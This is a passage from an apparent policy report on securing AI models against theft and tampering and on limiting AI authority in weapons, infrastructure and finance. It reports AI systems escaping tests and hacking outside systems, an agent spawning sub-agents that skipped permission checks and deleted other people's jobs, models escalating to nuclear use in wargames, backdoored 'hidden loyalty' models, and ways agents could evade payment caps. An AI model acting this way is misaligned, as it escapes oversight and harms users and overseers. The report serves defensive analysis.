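Possible attackers include criminals looking for something to sell, employees and contractors who already have access, and intelligence services that can combine hacking with bribery or burglary. They now also include AI systems inside the company. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face announced the attack days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it must prepare both for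 its models hacking their way out and for outsiders using AI models to break in. As an example of the second danger, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a bug hunt in which people used one company's model against another company's product.

### What theft and tampering do on each pathway

Theft most directly raises the risk of misuse. A criminal group couldn't afford to train a frontier model, but it might be able to run a stolen one on rented chips. The developer's account bans, filters and monitoring wouldn't apply to the stolen copy, and the developer couldn't recall it.

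Theft can also make a loss of control more likely by shrinking a cautious developer's lead. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six of them on safety tests. If the rival steals the weights and needs a month to get them running, the lead falls to one month. The company must then cut its tests short or let the rival move ahead with a model that neither has finished testing. The theft would also increase rivalry between governments. Even a false suspicion of theft could persuade the US government that its lead was gone and that American companies had to hurry.

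Tampering matters most for power grabs. Someone with access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it seemed to work normally but secretly served one person or group. If a government then used copies of that model in its drones, police databases and tax offices, one change during training would affect all of them. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A hidden loyalty would be more complicated than a reaction to a date, but the experiment makes it unwise to rely on later training to remove one.

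In a more recent Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, all drawn from the company's real training environments. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The result shows that a small part of the training material can change how a model behaves in quite different situations. The researchers weren't trying to plant a loyalty, so it doesn't show that a saboteur could produce a particular one this way.

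The invented table in the second section left the risk of accidents unchanged, which may be slightly too pessimistic because checks designed to catch a saboteur also catch honest mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and wrong settings. It had also accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking.

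### RAND's five levels

The common vocabulary for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. They identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security company. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

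| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
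| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same intelligence agency can appear at level 4 or level 5, depending on how badly its government wants the model. A company's defences could therefore become inadequate just because its next model is more valuable. Nevo and colleagues designed the scale to address the theft of weights, so a good rating is weak evidence that nobody could plant a hidden loyalty in the model.

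Many developers have built rising levels of security into their safety policies through "if-then" commitments, in which a company names a dangerous capability and the protection it must have in place before going further. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would need security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that a model able to automate AI research might call for security against states, because nobody could confidently say what it would be unable to develop next.

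### How secure the leading developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 in December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reached level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story, and the story doesn't establish how well Google, Meta or xAI protect their models.

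Anthropic's objection affects the exact rating more than the main conclusion. The company uses its own standard, ASL-3. A blog post about its latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that ASL-3 covers criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who use long chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop those attackers.

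In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard by changing a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 includes insider threats, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND's level 3. This may explain part of the disagreement.

### The main protections and how they fail

Most of the useful measures are ordinary security practices that companies apply more strictly than usual. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to approve access to weights, lets computers run only approved software, and limits how fast data can leave its systems.

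| Measure | How it helps | A sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer people with access | Leaves fewer accounts to hack and fewer people to bribe | The number of people with permanent access keeps growing |
| Isolated hardware | Separates weights from email, office laptops and the internet | Staff keep asking for exceptions, and managers grant them |
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying slow enough for someone to notice | Nobody can explain a large transfer |
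| Review of code and training changes | Stops one person from altering a model unnoticed | Reviewers approve changes too quickly to have read them |
| Vetting of staff and suppliers | Finds conflicts of interest and signs of outside pressure | Contractors get the same access with fewer checks |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps protect model weights from theft because the files are large. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but 23 days at a megabyte a second. The delay gives defenders time to stop the theft only if someone is monitoring the connection.

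Companies can also hire outsiders to attempt a theft, or leave fake weights where no honest employee would look for them, to test whether they would notice. These tests are important because a year without a detected theft could mean either that nobody got in or that the company missed a break-in. It would be a bad sign if a company learned of break-ins mostly from customers, journalists or the police.

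Anthropic's report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people. Staff found out only when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees.

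Human review can fail even when the automatic checks work. Anthropic found that its monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The same mistake would help a saboteur. Companies can test for it by secretly inserting harmless faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### What the highest level would cost

Anthropic's security push in 2026 gives some idea of the cost of getting closer to level 3. Starting in early April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also took researchers off training work and stopped developing most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers spent three months on this, at an assumed cost of $500,000 a year each, their work cost about $19 million, not counting the delayed products and research.

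A large company can absorb that, but a developer with about 30 employees told Painter that meeting advanced security requirements might mean stopping all its research and moving everyone to security. Strict rules could therefore drive small developers out of the field unless they can buy ready-made secure systems from suppliers.

Level 5 would require much more than extra engineers. The first version of the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan these years ahead. It aims for protection by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit group behind the standard, wants AI companies to prepare early enough to switch on level 5 within six months of deciding to. Without that preparation, a company that discovered in 2027 that its model was valuable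 enough to be a top-priority target for theft might have to wait for a new data centre.

Better security would also slow research. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, which could slow AI development. For example, a researcher might have to wait for permission to look up a colleague's experiment. It is also unclear whether engineers can secure the fast connections between distant data centres. If they can't, staff might have to carry large amounts of data on physical drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

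The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to contain an attack, and that monitoring methods used in ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster. If a cluster costs $10 billion and lasts five years, each day that a security alert keeps it idle wastes about $5.5 million of hardware. Managers would be tempted to leave it running while they investigated, which would give a thief more time.

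Governments would probably have to pay for part of this. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach it. Rosen wants the US government to give companies classified information about threats and specialist help. Official standards are at an early stage. NIST has published only a first draft of its analysis of AI data centre security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

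### What security cannot keep secret

Security can't keep a model's weights from attackers if the developer publishes them. It also does little to stop a researcher who changes jobs from sharing which experiments worked. A company can forbid the researcher to take documents, but a new employer may save months just by learning that an approach is worth trying.

Rivals can also train their own models on another model's outputs, known as distillation, without stealing its weights. The six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic tries to make distillation less useful by showing customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In its tests, other models trained on these outputs gained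 clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust". Better defences against distillation would give rivals more reason to steal the weights.

Even perfect security would protect a capability only until somebody else developed it. The best openly released models are some months behind the leaders, and researchers think China's use of open models is narrowing the gap, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports. A six-month delay would give the hospitals in the earlier example more than enough time for their ten weeks of repairs, but it would help little if nobody used the time.

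### When secrecy raises the risk

Security measures that keep the most dangerous models from thieves can also keep out people whose job is to check on the company, so more security does not always help. Representative Casar's follow-up letter to Anthropic listed questions that he thought it had not fully answered after its models broke into outside systems. One was whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Details of the attack might help a criminal, but a yes or no answer to that question probably would not.

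Companies can tighten security and still give outside safety researchers access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and saw five passages that the public version left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that the company also answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal review. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The company has fixed some of them, so in this case outside access improved its security. However, such access currently depends heavily on the company's consent, and a company with something to hide would be the least likely to give it.

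The greatest danger comes from the few people who keep access after everyone else loses it. Suppose a company cuts the number of employees who can change its most powerful model from 500 to ten. A foreign spy then has fewer people to recruit, but a chief executive who wants to build a hidden loyalty into the model also has fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might object. Requiring two people to approve each change doesn't help much if the chief executive can dismiss both of them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* made a related point about Mythos, arguing that holding such a model centralized power in a private company and made the model's weights more attractive to steal.

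In the invented table, better security stopped reducing total risk once it raised the risk of a power grab from 3% to about 4.5%. Whether real security measures would do that depends largely on whether they also constrain the people in charge. A company could give one of the two approvals to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, keep access logs that no single person can erase, and let outside reviewers compare the model it runs with the one it tested. These rules would make sabotage harder for both spies and executives. If a company spent heavily on keeping outsiders away but exempted its leaders from review, it would be guarding against theft, but its leaders could still build a hidden loyalty into the model.

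Strong security could also frighten a rival state. If Beijing could no longer see into American laboratories or interfere with them, it might fear a sudden breakthrough more, and a government determined to stop a training run would have fewer options short of bombing the data centre. Inspectors enforcing an international agreement would face the same barriers as spies. Companies building level 5 data centres should therefore plan from the start how inspectors could verify a limit on training without being able to copy the model, since adding inspection systems to a finished building would be much harder.

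## Limiting what AI may decide in weapons, infrastructure and finance

A company that protects a model from theft and sabotage may still connect it to a power station's controls, where limits on the model's authority reduce the harm it could do. An AI system that can't launch a missile, switch off a grid or send money is less dangerous whether it has the wrong goals, an attacker has hijacked it, it has made a mistake or its owner is misusing it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe doesn't require a hostile machine, because a system's effects depend on its capabilities, its permissions and the safeguards around it.

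Hard limits in a control system can stop a dangerous command whatever its cause. In February 2021, someone raised the lye setting at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator noticed and changed it back. The sheriff announced that a hacker had done it, but two years later the former city manager said it had probably been an employee's mistake. A controller that rejected any setting above 200 would have blocked the change in either case.

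### Four ways to set a limit

The simplest limit is to forbid an action, preferably by leaving out the connection that would make it possible. A hospital could let an AI system read drug records without connecting it to the infusion pumps. Anyone can check that the connection is missing, but the hospital also gives up any benefit the system might have brought by controlling the pumps.

A designer can instead require a person to approve each action the AI proposes. This suits rare decisions that can wait, such as opening a dam's floodgates when the river will take a day to rise.

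If decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, the designer may let the AI act while a human watches and can stop it, though this relies on the human noticing problems in time. An AI that adjusts the heating in an office block can work this way, because a bad choice leaves people cold for an hour.

A cap lets the AI act alone as long as its actions stay within a set size or speed. A purchasing agent might be allowed to spend up to $500 on an order and $5,000 in a day. The daily cap is necessary because an agent limited only by order size could place a thousand orders and spend $500,000. Caps work even when no one is monitoring the AI.

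All four limits are stronger when systems outside the model enforce them. Instructing a model never to pay more than $500 is weak protection, because a hijacked or misaligned model may ignore the instruction. If the bank rejects larger payments from the agent's account, the limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

Designers also have to decide which state of each system is safe, since switching off a ventilator or a city's electricity is dangerous. Shutting down a nuclear reactor is usually the cautious choice, so an AI could reasonably have more freedom to stop one than to start one.

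### When approval is not a limit

An approval step limits an AI system only if the person reviewing requests can recognize a bad one and is free to refuse it. Suppose an operator receives 600 requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each, without breaks. If one request in 6,000 is dangerous, the operator will approve sound requests for about ten shifts before a dangerous one arrives, and by then will have learned that approving is nearly always right. If caps handled the routine requests and only 20 a shift reached the operator, the operator would have 24 minutes to examine each.

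Human oversight weakens when operators have only seconds to decide, much as it does when they have too many requests to review. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the military had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators at the controls had little time or reason to disagree with it.

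The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes to decide on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles, and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The radar gave him evidence independent of the satellite system. An officer whose satellite alarm, radar summary and recommended response all came from the same AI model would have much less evidence for judging whether the alarm was real.

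An organization can measure whether its reviewers still check requests before approving them. If they accept almost every request, and do so faster each month, they may have stopped reading them. Managers can test this by adding a few requests that any careful reviewer would refuse, much as a developer can plant harmless faults to test those who check changes to its AI training.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

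Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some such commitment. The other two are Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

The Lima statement covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but most of the work that AI might do comes earlier. A system could interpret satellite images, estimate how many missiles are on the way, calculate how long the president has to decide, and rank the possible responses. This would comply with the statement because the president would still make the decision, even when shown a 98% probability of attack and a six-minute countdown. The statement also doesn't provide for inspections or define human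 control.

A stronger promise on nuclear weapons would limit AI's role in warning of an attack as well as in launching one. Governments could agree that no AI output may raise the alert level of nuclear forces unless people have confirmed it with a separate sensor. A country with missile submarines at sea would give up little by agreeing, because the submarines would survive a first strike and the country could take hours to respond. The states most tempted to automate may be those whose forces are most vulnerable, because a government that fears losing all its missiles in the first half-hour has more reason to want a machine that reacts quickly.

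### Rules for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

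*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the plans diplomats took to a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

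The conference ended on 21 November, a day late, with a weaker result. Governments gave experts two years to draw up rules but didn't decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states wanted a binding agreement but countries that already have the technology were reluctant. The Geneva process requires consensus, so those countries could block a binding agreement despite the 163 votes in New York.

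Even a non-binding text could be useful if it defined practical limits. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict others by type of target, area, duration and scale. Under such rules, an army might program a drone to attack only tanks, within an area two kilometres wide, for 20 minutes. The commander wouldn't approve each shot but would know roughly what the drone could hit.

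American policy is looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though they can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt. The directive therefore mostly governs how the Pentagon adopts weapons, and its effect on any particular shot depends on how the commander interprets "appropriate".

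The Pentagon now wants to adopt such weapons much faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. He called the change "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*).

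Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the schedule for establishing the Autonomous Warfare Command (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders plan to discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of December, send Donald Trump their choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command start operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

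The memo's mission statement focuses on building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. It doesn't mention human control, though the 2023 directive could still apply. A single headquarters might make limits easier to apply, since one commander could impose the same rules on every drone, but one bad order or faulty software update could then affect all of them. Congress could use the authorizing law to require the command to report every waiver and every attack outside a weapon's approved limits.

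### When a supplier sets the limits

Anthropic tried to set limits as a supplier by asking the US government for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts reached different results, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The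 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, because if a company could make an army's software refuse orders during a war, its chief executive would have power over the state that voters had not granted. But a president trying to seize power would also need the two uses Anthropic objected to, and punishing a supplier for objecting makes other suppliers less likely to object.

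Contracts are a weak way to set such limits because the army can buy from a less demanding company, and the supplier may never see what happens on a classified network. A law would bind every supplier and every administration, and courts and legislators could enforce it. Until such a law exists, a supplier's conditions may be among the few limits that anyone outside the military can insist on.

### Language models in simulated crises

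Since 2024, researchers have placed language models in invented crises to see how readily they escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had copies of one model lead eight invented countries while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. The options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

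Newer models haven't turned out to be peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides predicted the opponent's move, announced their intentions and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more violent one and revealed the change only to that side.

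| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 plays, because every model played each of its two rivals six times and itself once. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

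GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its plays without a deadline and in all of its plays with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler but much larger test. They gave eight models 76 crises written by experts in international relations, along with scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in fewer than 2%.

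Payne's results seem to differ from these partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision were independent, it would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The models' roles probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models played rulers who were trying to win and had a history of threats, while the others advised on a single choice.

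The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear recommendations averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Consistency alone would not make a model safe, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

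None of these experiments can show how likely an AI adviser would be to cause a war. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a story in which something dramatic should happen. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed options left out moves such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they let models reject the options in a sample of the crises, the models did so 19% of the time. Earlier research compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it covered only one scenario, a US–China wargame. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that such experiments can't replace history or studies of human decision-makers.

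The cause of the escalation is also unknown. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and argue that researchers need to find the cause. It could be the model's training, the instructions or the rules of the game, and each would need a different remedy. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns against using games run by language models to plan for real crises, because the model determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin would use them as stress tests, which can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. On that reading, the experiments are a good reason to keep models away from launch decisions, even if later experiments show no escalation.

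### Power stations, waterworks and factories

Industrial control systems open valves, start pumps and switch power lines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published joint guidance on using AI in these systems. It advises operators to keep a human responsible for important decisions, make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails, and be able to remove the AI from the process. The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control network for an AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to that network. Utilities are free to ignore the guidance unless a regulator makes it a rule.

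Keeping safety systems separate from control systems is an older engineering practice that suits AI well. A chemical plant usually has one system that runs the process and another, with its own sensors and valves, that shuts the process down if the pressure or temperature gets too high. An AI could run the first system to save energy. If it raised the pressure from 10 bar towards 20, the safety system would open a relief valve at 15, regardless of why the AI had raised it.

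Any separation between AI systems and safety controls has to work in practice. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant through its computer network. At least one controller had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the key in the position that allowed it. A fault in the attackers' software shut the plant down, and investigators then discovered the intrusion. An AI agent with broad access to the same network could have reached the controllers the same way.

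Manual fallback means that people can run the plant when the AI is off. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers went to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff still knew how to use them. A utility that lets AI run its network for five years may keep the switches but lose the skill. The best check is to run for a few hours without the AI every few months. If managers keep postponing the exercise because it is too risky, the fallback has already gone. (Restoring a society after a long failure takes much more than this.)

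Some automated decisions should not require human approval. Protective relays disconnect a damaged power line in about a tenth of a second, before an engineer could read the alarm, and waiting for approval would let the equipment burn out. These relays are safe partly because each follows a simple rule that engineers can test exhaustively. Replacing that rule with an AI model that nobody fully understands would remove this reason for trusting the relays.

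### How markets learned to limit fast machines

Finance has the longest experience of giving software authority to act faster than any human can. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators later found that the program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other traders' computers began rapidly trading the contracts with each other, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Within minutes the main share indexes, already down more than 4% that day, fell a further 5 to 6%.

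At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused futures trading for five seconds, which stopped the fall. Buyers returned and prices started to recover. But the pause didn't apply to individual shares, and many went on collapsing, some to a cent. The exchanges eventually cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The futures pause worked without anyone knowing what had caused the fall. Researchers still dispute how much the big sale mattered, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day.

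Circuit breakers of this kind now cover the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, trading generally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Individual shares have their own price bands and five-minute pauses. A badly chosen threshold can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced breakers that paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market at 7%. Because the two levels were so close together, investors had reason to sell before the market reached the second one. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators dropped the system.

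Position limits address a different failure, in which a firm's software takes on larger positions than the firm can afford. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the last. The change reactivated an old function on that server. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares Knight didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million, and another firm soon took it over.

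The Knight account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but nobody had connected the limit to software that could stop the orders. At the average pace that morning, an automatic limit would have stopped trading after about one second. Knight's staff made things worse when they intervened. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too. People who can stop a system need one tested switch that stops all of it, without having to diagnose the problem first.

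Neither episode was a catastrophe by the standards used for the other pathways. Knight's loss was less than 0.5% of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues' panel counted as catastrophic. The cases are useful mainly as evidence about how to design limits, since the same kinds of limit could restrain AI agents that buy computing power, hire people or control machinery.

AI could also make many firms fail in the same way at once. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, warned in 2024 that if firms relied on similar models and data, their trades could become more alike. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI, partly because they lacked comparable data. The board was also concerned that many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

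The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee went further in April 2025, suggesting that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or might jointly manipulate prices without their managers intending it. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had raised a similar concern about AI agents in February. Neither institution said it had seen this happen.

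In a laboratory trading game run by Federal Reserve economists, AI agents followed the crowd less than human traders had and relied more on their own information. But the agents could be led to herd when they were told to maximize profit. Limits on individual firms wouldn't help much if a hundred firms using the same model all sold up to their limits at once. Market-wide pauses would help, as would requiring firms to tell regulators which model they depend on.

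### What limits cost and how they leak

Limits on what AI may decide can slow a military down, and a rival may not accept the same limits. An attack drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 600 metres while an operator takes 20 seconds to approve a shot. An army that insisted on approval for each defensive shot could lose soldiers to one that didn't. Delay matters much less in a planned attack on a barracks, which will still be there in an hour. Governments can therefore automate close defence within a small area and require human approval for attacks. They also benefit from some limits whatever a rival does, such as limits on launching nuclear weapons, because a faster launch doesn't help a country that is reacting to a false alarm.

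*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that agreements between states face a harder problem, because no method exists to verify whether a military model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors may not need one for nuclear weapons, because they could in principle check that a launch order passes through equipment that two people must operate by hand, though governments would hesitate to show them the equipment. Drones are much harder to inspect, because an army could demonstrate a version that requires human approval and remove that requirement with a software update the same day. Records of who approved each attack might later reveal cheating, if the army kept them honestly. For now, limits on drones depend mainly on each country's own laws and officers.

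Human approval also doesn't protect against misuse by the person who gives it. An automated army has no soldiers who might refuse orders, so, as with changes to a model, this limit protects better against a power grab if one of the approvers is someone the leader can't easily dismiss.

Limits on AI decisions weaken even without an attack, because people loosen them for convenience. A manager who trusts an AI after 1,000 correct proposals may reasonably stop checking small ones, then raise the threshold for what counts as small. Each step looks sensible because nothing has gone wrong. AI agents can also bypass limits themselves, as agents at Anthropic did when they skipped permission checks and deleted other people's jobs. A growing list of permanent exceptions is a sign that the limits are weakening. Organizations can slow this by giving each exception an expiry date and requiring someone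 outside the team to renew it.

An AI system that can only talk may still get people to act for it. The chatbot in the Chinese cargo ship story had no authority over any aircraft, but people launched them because they believed its false report. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing systems could raise the risk of nuclear war in this way, by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up a crisis and flooding decision-makers with information. Limiting an AI's authority can't prevent this by itself, but it does ensure that the AI would have to persuade a person. An organization can make that harder by requiring evidence from a source independent of the AI, as Petrov had with his radar.

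An AI system can also get around limits on its own permissions by acting through other software. An agent that can't make payments might ask another agent that can, or write a script that a colleague runs without reading. If each payment is capped at $10,000, an agent could also split a forbidden $990,000 transfer into a hundred payments of $9,900. The bank is more likely to catch this if it adds up all payments leaving the account, whichever person or program ordered them, and holds any further payments once the total passes a set limit.

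## Putting AI in defenders' hands first

A bank can cap its own AI agents' spending, but the cap won't apply to a thief's agents. To defend against those, the bank needs systems that are hard to break into, which AI can help build.

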